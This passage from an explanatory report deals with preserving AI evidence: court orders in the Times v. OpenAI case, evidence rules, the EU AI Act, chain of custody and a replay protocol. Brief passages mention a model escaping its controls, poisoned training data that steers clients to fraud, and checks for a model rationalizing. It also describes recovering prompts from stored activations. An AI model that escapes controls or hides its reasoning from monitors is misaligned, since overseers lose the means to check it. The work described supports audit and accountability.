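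*Before the Choice* checked its recordings by fixing the exact revision of the model's files and recalculating the next-token scores from the saved activations. Each score had to be within 0.25 of the model's own. It also repeated each capture 20 times to see whether the results matched bit for bit, and verified a hash of every file before deleting the temporary storage on the GPU server. These checks are practical for an experiment that saves one token per question, but repeating every capture 20 times would take far too much computation in a live service. An operator could repeat captures for a small sample of requests each day.

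### Why activations need the same protection as chats

If an operator tried to protect its users by deleting the text of their conversations and keeping only the activations, much of the text could still be recovered.

The last layer's activations are the easiest to read, because a fixed table of weights turns them into scores for the next token. Anyone with the table can compute these scores and take the highest-scoring token at each position. In Karvonen and colleagues' wrong-seed tests, two independent random draws agreed at 76% to 85% of positions, and the highest-scoring token should match the one in the reply at least as often. For models like theirs, the last layer alone would therefore reveal more than three-quarters of a reply's tokens. The user's words would be harder to recover this way, since the model didn't choose them.

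Someone with all the weights could also recover the prompt. The activation of the first token depends on that token alone, so an attacker could run every token in the vocabulary through the model and see which one produces the saved numbers. The attacker could then find each later token in the same way. For 2,500 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this would take at most 250 million short calculations, and far fewer if the attacker tried the likeliest tokens first. Rounding should rarely lead to the wrong token, because a different token normally changes an activation by much more than rounding does. The method might also work on fingerprints if the operator kept one for every token, although fingerprints contain fewer numbers to tell the candidates apart.

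An activation can reveal something about a conversation even without this search. NLA descriptions of activations usually get the subject of the text right, even where the details are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions also revealed traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the context.

Activations can contain guesses that appear nowhere in the chat. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one such conversation, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the model switched to it, and before the user had written anything that plausibly suggested it. The activations seemed to contain a guess that the user was really a Russian speaker. A company that stored those activations would hold a guess about the user's background that the user had never seen and could not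 correct.

The KV cache is also computed from the user's text, so it needs similar care. Galahad ties each saved cache to one customer and one model, does not load it for anyone else, and can encrypt it on disk. A provider could protect stored activations in the same way, and apply the controls that kept Anthropic's engineers from reading users' conversations during the 2025 faults. If a user asks the provider to delete a chat, the provider should also delete the activations, any per-token fingerprints, and the saved cache entries.

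## What courts and statutes have required companies to keep

In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had asked it to delete. The order came in a copyright suit that The New York Times had filed in December 2023. The orders in that case dealt with the text of conversations, which an investigator needs for any replay.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

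The New York Times accused OpenAI of training models on its articles and letting ChatGPT reproduce them, and it wanted users' conversations as evidence. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, so in January 2025 the Times and several other publishers asked the court to stop the deletions. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users had deleted. By May, OpenAI had not told her whether it would. Her *Order* of 13 May (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

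The next day, OpenAI asked Judge Wang to reconsider the order. In an objection filed in June, OpenAI (2025) called it "sweeping, unprecedented" and argued that it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that Wang thought it too early to decide whether the burden was disproportionate. Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, also left the order in place. Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) that he considered it fair to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

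The order applied to OpenAI's consumer plans, its Team plan and ordinary API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, or to businesses with a zero-data-retention agreement, whose prompts and replies OpenAI never stores. OpenAI said the order couldn't affect data it had not stored, and the same reasoning would exclude activations that were never stored.

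The broad duty lasted four and a half months. The two sides agreed to end it as of 26 September 2025, and in October the court approved their *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

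The publishers asked OpenAI for 120 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and in December she refused to reconsider. District Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026, rejecting the argument that production would invade users' privacy, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

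Removing identifying details can make a log unsuitable for replay. OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December with about 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand for each of the 15.4 million logs that Wang mentioned at a hearing. She called the data unusable, and OpenAI later supplied a version with fewer redactions. Even light redaction would be a problem for an investigator trying to reproduce activations, because replacing a name with a placeholder changes every activation after it. The investigator would need the unredacted original, which only OpenAI holds.

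In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes them as conversations from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text. The publishers say neither set includes data on the web pages ChatGPT retrieved while answering, so replies that drew on those pages could not be replayed from these logs.

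### Missing logs and missing documentation

In July 2026 the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for losing evidence. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, destroyed virtually all of its API logs, and compressed tens of billions of other logs into an unsearchable form. They also say that more than a million conversations chosen for the 20-million sample disappeared while the May order was in force, and that OpenAI replaced these and another 731,402 affected by a processing error.

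These are one side's claims. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI's timeline of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, runs to October 2026 and lists no ruling on the sanctions motion.

Compressed logs are slow to search, but if the compression is lossless, an investigator can unpack the disputed conversation and recover the text needed to replay it. If the log has been deleted, the investigator can't replay the conversation to reproduce its activations.

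The motion also quotes a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI's lawyers told the publishers that the company had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs. Such documentation would matter a great deal to an expert trying to determine from a log which model version, server settings or tools were used to produce a reply.

Wang's May order covers output log data, and the October stipulation concerns only the tables where OpenAI had stored it. Neither mentions weights, server settings or activations. This suits a copyright claim, which depends mainly on what ChatGPT wrote. The firm in the fraud example could not expect an order like Wang's to preserve the quantized file, the batch sizes or the record of which server handled the request, so it would have to ask for each by name. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What "AI Discovery" Means* (2025) suggests that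 a court might grant some of these requests. It includes the model's name, request IDs and settings among the data that may be relevant in a dispute, but describes system-wide logs as usually out of reach.

### The duty to preserve

Under American common law, a company has to keep relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates litigation, which can happen well before anyone sues. According to *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a guide by the law firm Kilpatrick, no court has created a special standard for AI records. A company that anticipates a suit has to suspend its routine deletion, including any automatic deletion it can control on a supplier's servers.

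Companies with short retention periods can delete evidence before this duty begins. Suppose the chatbot in the fraud example ran on OpenAI's API and wrote the disputed sentence on 1 March. OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, so it would delete its copy at the end of the month. If the firm's lawyers write to the chatbot company on 10 April, the company has to stop deleting its own records from that day. By then OpenAI's copy is already gone, and probably nobody broke a rule by deleting it.

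Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a court may do when a party loses electronic information. According to an August 2026 analysis in *Subject to Inquiry*, the blog of the law firm McGuireWoods, the rule applies if the party had a duty to preserve the information and lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and if the information cannot be restored or replaced through additional discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. If the loss also harms the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm. It can tell the jury to assume that the lost information was unfavourable, dismiss a claim or enter judgment by default only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

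Much depends on whether the discarded activations can be replaced. A provider that has kept the exact weights, token IDs and settings can argue that a replay replaces them. The firm could object that the replay is only approximate, but a court would probably accept the small risk of a different probe result if the probe's score was far from the threshold. The provider's argument is much weaker if it has deleted the weights, or if a fault like the one that corrupted Claude's output on TPU servers in 2025 may have altered the original run.

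The firm also has to show that the loss harmed it, and New York decisions differ on how much it must prove. Wang has relied on a ruling that requires the complaining party to show that the lost information would have affirmatively supported its claim. The News Plaintiffs cite another decision from the same court, which requires only that the surviving evidence plausibly suggest the lost data could have helped. The firm could meet either standard with a replay, which would show roughly what the lost activations contained. Without the weights, it would have to persuade the court that activations nobody can estimate had value as evidence.

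Wang applied the stricter requirement to the Times itself. The newspaper used an internal tool called ChatExplorer to send prompts to OpenAI's models, and its lawyers had ordered staff to keep the logs. The employee responsible believed the system stored them for a year, but it kept them for only 90 days. When the Times noticed, it moved the remaining logs to longer-term storage. OpenAI asked for the surviving logs and for testimony about the lost ones. In September 2025 Wang refused both requests because the logs were not relevant to the case, so Rule 37(e) did not apply to their accidental loss. A party that wants activations would also have to explain how the model's internal state is relevant to its legal claim.

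A company that breaks a court order can be sanctioned under a different provision, Rule 37(b), which doesn't require proof of intent. The publishers rely on both rules. An order that named the weights and settings would therefore protect the firm better than the general duty does, even if it didn't add to what the provider already had to keep.

Another difficulty is that the companies in the fraud example hold different records. A party must produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control", which can include data held by a supplier if the party has a legal right or practical ability to get it. The chatbot company can probably get its own usage records from the provider this way, but it is unlikely to have any right to the provider's weights. According to Subject to Inquiry, a company that only licenses an AI tool may be able to distinguish itself from OpenAI, which built the tool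 in dispute. If the firm sues only the chatbot company, it would normally need to subpoena the provider, and should do so before the provider retires the model.

### Does the duty reach GPU memory?

Rule 34, which governs requests for documents and data, covers information "stored in any medium from which information can be obtained". It covers activations only if a number that a chip holds for a fraction of a second counts as "stored". Two older decisions offer some guidance.

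In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued the operators of TorrentSpy, a search site for files that people shared over BitTorrent. The studios wanted to know which files users had requested and from which internet addresses. The operators had left logging switched off, so this data disappeared after passing through the web server's working memory. A magistrate judge in Los Angeles held that working memory is a medium and that the data in it was stored, however briefly. She ordered the operators to begin keeping the data, with users' addresses masked, but did not punish them for what they had already lost. She said parties in other cases would not always have to save such data, but she required it here because the data could decide the case, the studios had no other source for it, and the operators had given no credible evidence that saving it would be too burdensome. A district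 judge upheld the order.

In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2004), a magistrate judge in New York refused Convolve's request to sanction the disk-drive maker Seagate, which it had also sued, for not saving oscilloscope readings. Seagate's engineers had tuned drives while watching an oscilloscope, an instrument that draws an electrical signal as a curve on a screen. The judge refused because each reading lasted only until the next adjustment, Seagate had no business reason to keep the readings, and saving them would have taken extraordinary effort.

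A party seeking activations would rely on *Bunnell*. GPU memory is a medium just as a web server's memory is, and tools such as DMI can copy activations from it while slowing the server by only a few percent in some tests. Providers that run misuse probes on live traffic also have a business use for the activations, whereas Seagate had none for its curves. An operator that already reads an activation to decide whether to block a reply would struggle to argue that it is too fleeting to capture.

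The provider would cite *Convolve* and argue that activations take up too much space to keep. TorrentSpy's records in *Bunnell* were short lines of text that ordinary server software could have logged. If each conversation in the 20-million sample were as long as the fraud exchange, the token IDs would take up about 200 GB, one layer of activations about 410 TB, and all 32 layers about 13,000 TB. The provider could also argue that the studios in *Bunnell* had no other way to get the data, whereas a replay can recover most of what the activations contained.

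The provider seems to have the better case for ordinary traffic. The timing also favours it, because the activations behind the disputed reply were gone long before the firm's letter arrived. Even in *Bunnell*, the order applied only to data that had not yet passed through memory. If the chatbot kept repeating the claim, a court could make a similar order limited to future chats that name the firm. Recording one layer for 1,000 such chats a month would take about 20 GB, so volume would no longer be much of an objection.

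Neither decision binds courts elsewhere, and both predate the current, 2015 version of Rule 37(e). Subject to Inquiry notes that courts don't appear to have settled what reasonable steps are for AI data, although some have warned against treating short-lived information differently from other records. Information that an operator has saved is much simpler, because weights and logged probe scores, fingerprints or activations are electronic records like any others. Even in bf16, a 70-billion-weight model takes up less space than the token IDs in the calculation above. A judge who wanted to protect the firm's ability to investigate could order the provider to keep the weights, token IDs and settings, which would cost very little.

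### Suits over a particular model

Parties have occasionally asked for the models themselves. In a California copyright suit, several authors requested all the models used for ChatGPT, and OpenAI told the court in December 2024 that the request was unduly burdensome, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks to Limit 'Models' It Must Produce in Copyright Case* (2024). The authors wanted the models to prove copying, which has little to do with reconstructing one reply.

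Product-liability suits give a party a stronger reason to want a particular version of a model. Fortune (2025) reported on a wrongful-death suit in which the estate of a woman killed by her son alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. The estate also accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of approving a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 after cutting safety tests short. A court deciding whether that version was defective could hardly rely on tests of a later one.

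OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o, which was central to nearly a dozen suits, on 13 February 2026, according to Briefly's *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths*. Withdrawing a model from service does not delete its weights, and OpenAI would take a serious legal risk if it discarded weights relevant to suits already under way. But the plaintiffs' experts can no longer test the model as ordinary users, and would need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order to test it.

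The model's internal state may matter less in defamation cases. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that someone had accused the host of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and the host had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Fault in defamation concerns what people at a company knew or should have known, and activations are not evidence of that. A judge might therefore treat a request for the activations behind the fraud sentence as Wang treated the ChatExplorer logs.

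The weights could still be relevant because an expert could give the same model the same question a thousand times and count how often it invents a conviction. If it did so in a large share of replies, the firm could argue that ordinary testing would have revealed the problem. This experiment requires the right version of the model but not the exact batch or seed.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically as they run, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how the systems work. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for a company or public body that uses the system. Other laws, especially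 data protection laws, can change the period.

With six months' retention instead of 30 days, a log made on 1 March in the example above would have survived until September, well after the lawyers' letter. But Article 12 does not list activations or weights, and a record of times, inputs, outputs and versions would probably satisfy it. A chatbot that answers general questions about companies is not usually a high-risk system, so these duties would not help the firm.

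Article 73 comes closer to protecting a reproducible system. If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, such as a death, its provider must investigate and must report the incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it. Until the provider has told the authorities what it intends to do, it may not alter the system while investigating in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that replaced the sampler or recompiled the server software while looking for a bug could break this rule, since it might never be able to reproduce the bug afterwards. It is less clear whether the rule covers an urgent repair made outside any investigation.

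The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An incident in 2026 may therefore fall outside these rules even if they later cover that kind of system.

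The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software such as AI systems. Under Article 9, an injured person who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

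These rules make the manufacturer bear some of the consequences of lost evidence, but they don't specify what it must store. A company might argue that a log it deleted on schedule is not "at its disposal". But it could struggle to rebut a presumption if it no longer had the weights or settings needed to show that the system had worked properly. Under the directive's preamble, courts can require the defendant to compile new documents from evidence it already has. A replay goes beyond compiling because it requires running a model, so a claimant who wanted one would have to persuade a national court to extend the idea to cover it.

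The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data. The relatives in a wrongful-death case could use it if a recent enough product caused the harm. The firm in the fraud example could not, because it is a company and its complaint is about its reputation.

### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require them to report such incidents within 72 hours. Both laws target catastrophic risks, so a false statement about a firm would not trigger a report.

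A report also doesn't preserve the system it describes. A developer could tell New York within 72 hours that a model had escaped its controls and still delete the logs a month later on its usual schedule. State officials would then have the developer's account, but nobody could check it with a replay. A separate duty, such as the one that begins when the developer anticipates a lawsuit, would have to require it to halt the deletion. The developer would also have to keep the version of the model involved, as well as its transcripts.

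### Character.AI's bankruptcy

All of these duties depend on a company still existing to carry them out. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 while facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval.

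According to the company's announcement of the auction result, the service will keep running and user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. This protects children's privacy, but it also separates minors' chats from the platform that produced them. To replay one of those conversations, an expert would need the text from whoever keeps the excluded data and the matching version of the model from whoever keeps the old weights. The buyer has a commercial reason to maintain the models it still runs, but much less reason to store versions that Character.AI had already replaced. A voluntary promise to keep weights, like Anthropic's, would not solve this either, because it lasts only as long as the company. Lawyers for the families would need to ask the bankruptcy court to name someone who must hold both the chats and the old models until their cases end.

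## Chain of custody for a reconstructed internal state

Anyone who took charge of Character.AI's old models and chats would have to show that nobody had altered them. Lawyers do this with a chain of custody, a record of who held an item of evidence, when, and what they did to it. A replay needs a longer record than a seized laptop does. The record has to cover the expert's run of the model as well as the files that went into it, because the activations brought to court did not exist as a file until that run.

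### What to collect first

In August 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun proposed a process with four phases: collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. For collection, they adapt RFC 3227, a 2002 internet guideline that advises investigators to start with whatever will disappear soonest. Its order begins with a computer's processor state and memory and ends with archive storage. Their order follows the stages of running and training a model.

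| Order | Evidence | In the fraud example | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip memory (activations, KV cache) | The state behind "convicted" | Nobody, unless the provider recorded it |
| 2 | The assembled context | Instructions, news articles and question, as the model received them | Whichever company logged it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Search results on their way to the chatbot | The chatbot company, if it was capturing traffic |
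| 4 | The servers' main memory | The state of the serving program | Each company, for its own servers |
| 5 | Serving logs | Times, request ID, routing | Both companies |
| 6 | Document store | The articles that the search tool could find | The chatbot company |
| 7 | Agent traces and memory | A record of the search | The chatbot company |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | The model | The provider |
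| 9 | Training data and history | Where the model might have learned about the firm | The provider |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the longest-lasting evidence is often the hardest for the injured party to reach. An investigator with the context and the weights can recompute the activations by replaying the model, so losing the chip memory matters less than losing the context. The firm's first letter should begin by asking both companies to preserve the token IDs and server settings. The weights will probably remain available for a few more weeks, unless the provider has announced a retirement date.

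Each party's access determines what it can do in the later phases. The provider has white-box access, so it can hash and sign the weights, probe activations and test whether particular training data caused the reply. The chatbot company has grey-box access, so it can freeze dated copies of its document store and settings, match log entries and rerun the search, but it can't compute activations. The firm has black-box access and can preserve only the reply, the time and whatever model name it saw. To get anything more, it needs the companies' cooperation or a court order.

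In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, an assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider traces this to poisoned training examples with high confidence. A regulator who has only the outputs reaches a low-confidence finding, partly because the provider has since updated the model. The regulator lacks "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a reply and the model version, settings, retrieved documents and server conditions that produced it. The signed receipt described earlier would come close to providing this if the provider added a hash of the weights and settings. The process is preliminary, and nobody has yet evaluated it on real investigations.

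### Copied evidence and recomputed evidence

Investigators normally copy a suspect's disk and examine the copy. The examiner can show that the two are identical by comparing their hashes, and an examiner for the other side can repeat the work on another copy. RFC 3227 and ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard for identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence, deal mainly with evidence that can be copied and checked this way.

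*On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) lists five principles for sound digital evidence. The data should be unchanged since collection, and investigators should document all known errors, use published and accepted methods, get consistent results each time and have enough experience. A token log can meet the first requirement, but it doesn't apply to replayed activations, which are recomputed and can't be compared with the originals because those no longer exist. An expert has to rely on the requirements about errors and consistent results instead.

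ISO/IEC 27037 defines a result as repeatable if the same tools under the same conditions produce it again, and reproducible if different tools or conditions do. A deterministic server makes a replay repeatable to the last bit. Different GPUs can reproduce it only approximately, so an expert has to state how large a difference is acceptable.

It helps to keep the records, the recomputed state and the expert's interpretation in separate parts of the file, because the party offering them has to show different things about each.

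| Part of the file | Contents | What the party has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | Token IDs, weights, server settings, any stored fingerprints | Nobody has changed them since the reply, and the server used them to produce it |
| Recomputed state | Activations from the replay | The replay used those records, and its numbers are within a stated distance of the originals |
| Expert's reading | A probe's verdict, or a description of an activation | The tool measures what the expert claims, with a known error rate on similar text |

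An error in the records makes everything computed from them unreliable. But if a judge rejects the probe, another expert can still analyze the replayed activations with a better tool.

Natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details, so in its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic generated five descriptions for each response when it looked for signs that Claude was rationalizing. It counted a signal as stable only if at least three of the five showed signs of rationalization at ten or more tokens. An investigator can use this method to check whether a reading is consistent, but the reading could pass even if the activations came from the wrong model.

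### What a hash can show

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of the text "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Suppose the chatbot company hashed the token IDs on 1 March, the day of the disputed reply, and sent the hash to the user. If an expert hashes the company's file in June and gets the same value, the file matches the one hashed in March, and nobody has since replaced "acquitted" with "convicted".

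The match doesn't show that the file was correct in March. If an employee had edited the reply before the company computed the hash, the altered file would still match. The hash also contains no date, so the user's copy of the message that delivered it proves the timing. The hash doesn't show how the text was produced, which the seed test checks.

Hashes are also a poor way to compare a replay with the original run. If one bit differs among the 4,096 numbers of an activation, the hash will change completely, just as it would if the expert had loaded the wrong model. An operator that recorded activations should hash the recording to protect it, but an expert checking a replay needs a measure of distance, such as the one Karvonen and colleagues use for fingerprints.

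Converting a model to another file format, or splitting it into a different number of files, changes the files' hashes even if every weight stays the same. The provider should keep the files exactly as the server loaded them.

### Chained logs and signed weights

A single hash protects one file. To protect a sequence of events, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, link each log entry to the one before it:

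*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *H* is SHA-256, and the first entry uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. A much weaker function shows how the links work. It represents each entry by a number, multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the entry, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The first entry uses 1 as the previous hash.

| Event | Entry | Hash | Entry after tampering | Hash after tampering |
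|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server loads weights | 12 | 43 | 12 | 43 |
| Server sends the disputed reply | 45 | 20 | 46 | 21 |
| Engineer updates the server | 30 | 68 | 30 | 2 |

If somebody changes 45 to 46 without updating the hashes, an auditor who recalculates them will get 21 where the log has 20. Ojewale and colleagues' software includes a program that does this check and reports the first mismatch.

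A company that controls the whole log could also rewrite the later hashes, so that the chain becomes 43, 21, 2 and passes the check. It could also delete the final entry, which leaves a shorter chain, 43 and 20, with no mismatch. Someone outside the company who had received the final value, 68, would catch either change. Ojewale and colleagues suggest lodging hashes with an outside timestamping service, having each writer sign its own entries, or letting a neutral party keep the ledger. Sending out one hash a day would take only 32 bytes.

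A provider can publish a signed reference to a log entry, along with harmless details such as the model version and the hash of the weights, and keep the full entry private until a court asks for it. Publishing the hash of a short user message is riskier, since anyone can hash likely messages until one matches. Adding a long, secret random number to the message before hashing it prevents this.

Even an unaltered log records the order of events but not their causes. If a company changed its chatbot's standing instructions at 9:00 and the chatbot falsely reported a criminal conviction at 9:20, an expert would have to rerun the prompt with both versions of the instructions to find out whether the change affected the output.

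A large model's weights usually take up many files, so the provider lists the hash of each file and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key approved exactly those files. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 140-gigabyte model takes 140 seconds. The signature doesn't show that the server loaded those files on 1 March. To show that, the server has to log the hash of the list each time it starts.

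Custody is simplest when the model ran on the user's own computer. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined three popular programs for running models locally and recovered plain-text prompt histories and logs of which models the user had run. The programs' model files combine the weights, tokenizer and quantization details. An ordinary copy of the disk can therefore preserve most of what a replay needs, and the standards for copied evidence apply with little adjustment. Murtuza studied personal computers and left servers for future work.

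### The federal evidence rules

In a US federal court, a party has to authenticate an item by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims. This is a low bar. Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the party meet it by describing a process or system and showing that it produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate from a qualified person can replace a live witness for records that such a system generated. Rule 902(14) allows the same for data copied from a device or file, which the person usually verifies by comparing hashes.

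| Item in the fraud case | Likely route |
|---|---|
| The log of token IDs | Rule 902(13), with a certificate from an engineer who knows the logging system |
| A copy of the weights | Rule 902(14), with matching hashes |
| Activations recorded on 1 March | Rule 902(13) for the recording and Rule 902(14) for the copy |
| Activations from a replay | Rule 901(b)(9) or 902(13), with evidence of how close replays come to original runs |
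| The expert's interpretation | Rule 702, on expert testimony |

Rule 902(14) doesn't fit a replay because nobody copied the activations from anywhere. Rule 901(b)(9) fits better, but it requires an "accurate result," which could mean two things for a replay. A party can fairly easily show that the replay accurately computes what the model does with this text. It is harder to show that the numbers match those from 1 March. The certificate should state which of these claims it supports.

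Critics of Rule 901(b)(9) complain that it confuses authenticity with reliability. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on the *Texas Law Review*'s website, an October 2025 memo to the federal rule-makers warned that abolishing the rule could have unintended effects on simpler machine-generated evidence. For now, both sides in the fraud case can use the rule.

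Authenticating the activations doesn't settle whether they are reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) stresses that a certificate under Rule 902(13) leaves the other side free to argue that the information is wrong. An expert who interprets the activations must also satisfy Rule 702, which requires the party calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges also consider the method's error rate, whether it can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, and how widely experts accept it. Rounding error in a replay is easy to measure, so the recomputed state should do well on these criteria. A description from a natural language autoencoder, a method published only in May 2026, would be much harder to defend on them.

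Rule 702 may not apply if nobody testifies as an expert. Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), that the rules are mostly adequate for AI evidence but leave a gap when ordinary witnesses report what an AI system concluded. In the fraud case, a customer-service manager might testify that the company's dashboard marked the reply "probably false" without knowing how the probe behind that label worked.

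Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to such evidence. The public could comment on a draft from August 2025 to February 2026. On 7 May 2026 the Advisory Committee revised the draft but recommended no action on it. It agreed that the new version would need another round of public comment but decided not to start one yet. In June the Standing Committee, which oversees the Advisory Committee, sent the proposal back for more study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The Advisory Committee planned an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

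The revised draft is a useful checklist for anyone preparing a replay, although it is not binding. Its explanatory note suggests that judges consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether its output "can be reproduced or audited". It also suggests they consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been proved, though validation studies showing a low error rate may be enough to prove it.

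The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), to hold in reserve. A party claiming that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to offer evidence of the fabrication, and the party offering the item would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. This suits a fake video better than a disputed chatbot transcript, where everyone agrees that generative AI wrote the reply and the argument is about whether a person changed it afterwards.

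### A custody file for the fraud reply

Suppose the provider served the chatbot's model in bf16 on H100 GPUs. With each reply, it sent the chatbot company the token IDs, the sampling seed and activation fingerprints, all covered by a signed receipt. It didn't log batch sizes. The chatbot wrote the disputed sentence on 1 March, and the firm's letter arrived on 10 April.

On 10 April the chatbot company suspends deletion, exports its records and sends their hashes to everyone involved. A hash lets recipients check later whether an item has changed without revealing its contents, so the provider can share a hash of its weights too.

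| Sealed item | Supplied by | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs, seed and sampling settings | Chatbot company | The provider's signature from 1 March |
| Activation fingerprints | Chatbot company | The same signature |
| Weights | Provider | The signed list of hashes from the model's release |
| Server software, chat template and settings | Provider | Hash of the complete software image, and the log entry from when the server started |
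| Probe, threshold and scoring code | The side that wants to use the probe | Hash, exchanged before the replay |
| Replay protocol | Both sides | Hash, exchanged before the replay |
| Control texts and their known results | A neutral expert | Hash exchanged before the replay, contents disclosed afterwards |

The protocol fixes every choice that could affect the result. The probe will read layer 16 at the token before "convicted", with a threshold of 3.00. The expert will run the replay eight times. Four runs will process the whole text at once in bf16, at batch sizes of 1, 4, 8 and 16. Two will process the whole text at once in fp32. The other two will feed in the recorded tokens one at a time in bf16 with a KV cache.

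Before working on the disputed reply, the expert tests the set-up on controls. The first group is 300 ordinary replies that the same service generated in February and March, each with its own signed fingerprints. The expert replays them, measures how far each replayed fingerprint is from the stored one, and sets the tolerance so that 99% of the replies pass.

The remaining controls contain deliberate faults. The expert replays some of the 300 replies on a 4-bit copy of the weights, removes a news article from the context of others, and changes one word in the rest. These replays should fail the test. If many of them pass, the tolerance is too loose to detect the faults that matter, and the expert has to report that the test doesn't work. Changing a word can affect only the fingerprints that come after it, so the expert has to compare individual positions as well as the average.

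The probe needs controls of its own, such as true and false statements about firms whose court records the expert has checked. If the provider logged its probe's verdicts at the time, the expert can also see how often a replay reverses them. Suppose all 300 verdicts stay the same. If replays reversed 1% of verdicts, a clean run of 300 would occur only about one time in twenty:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The expert can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. A court could weigh that figure, and the other side could repeat the test.

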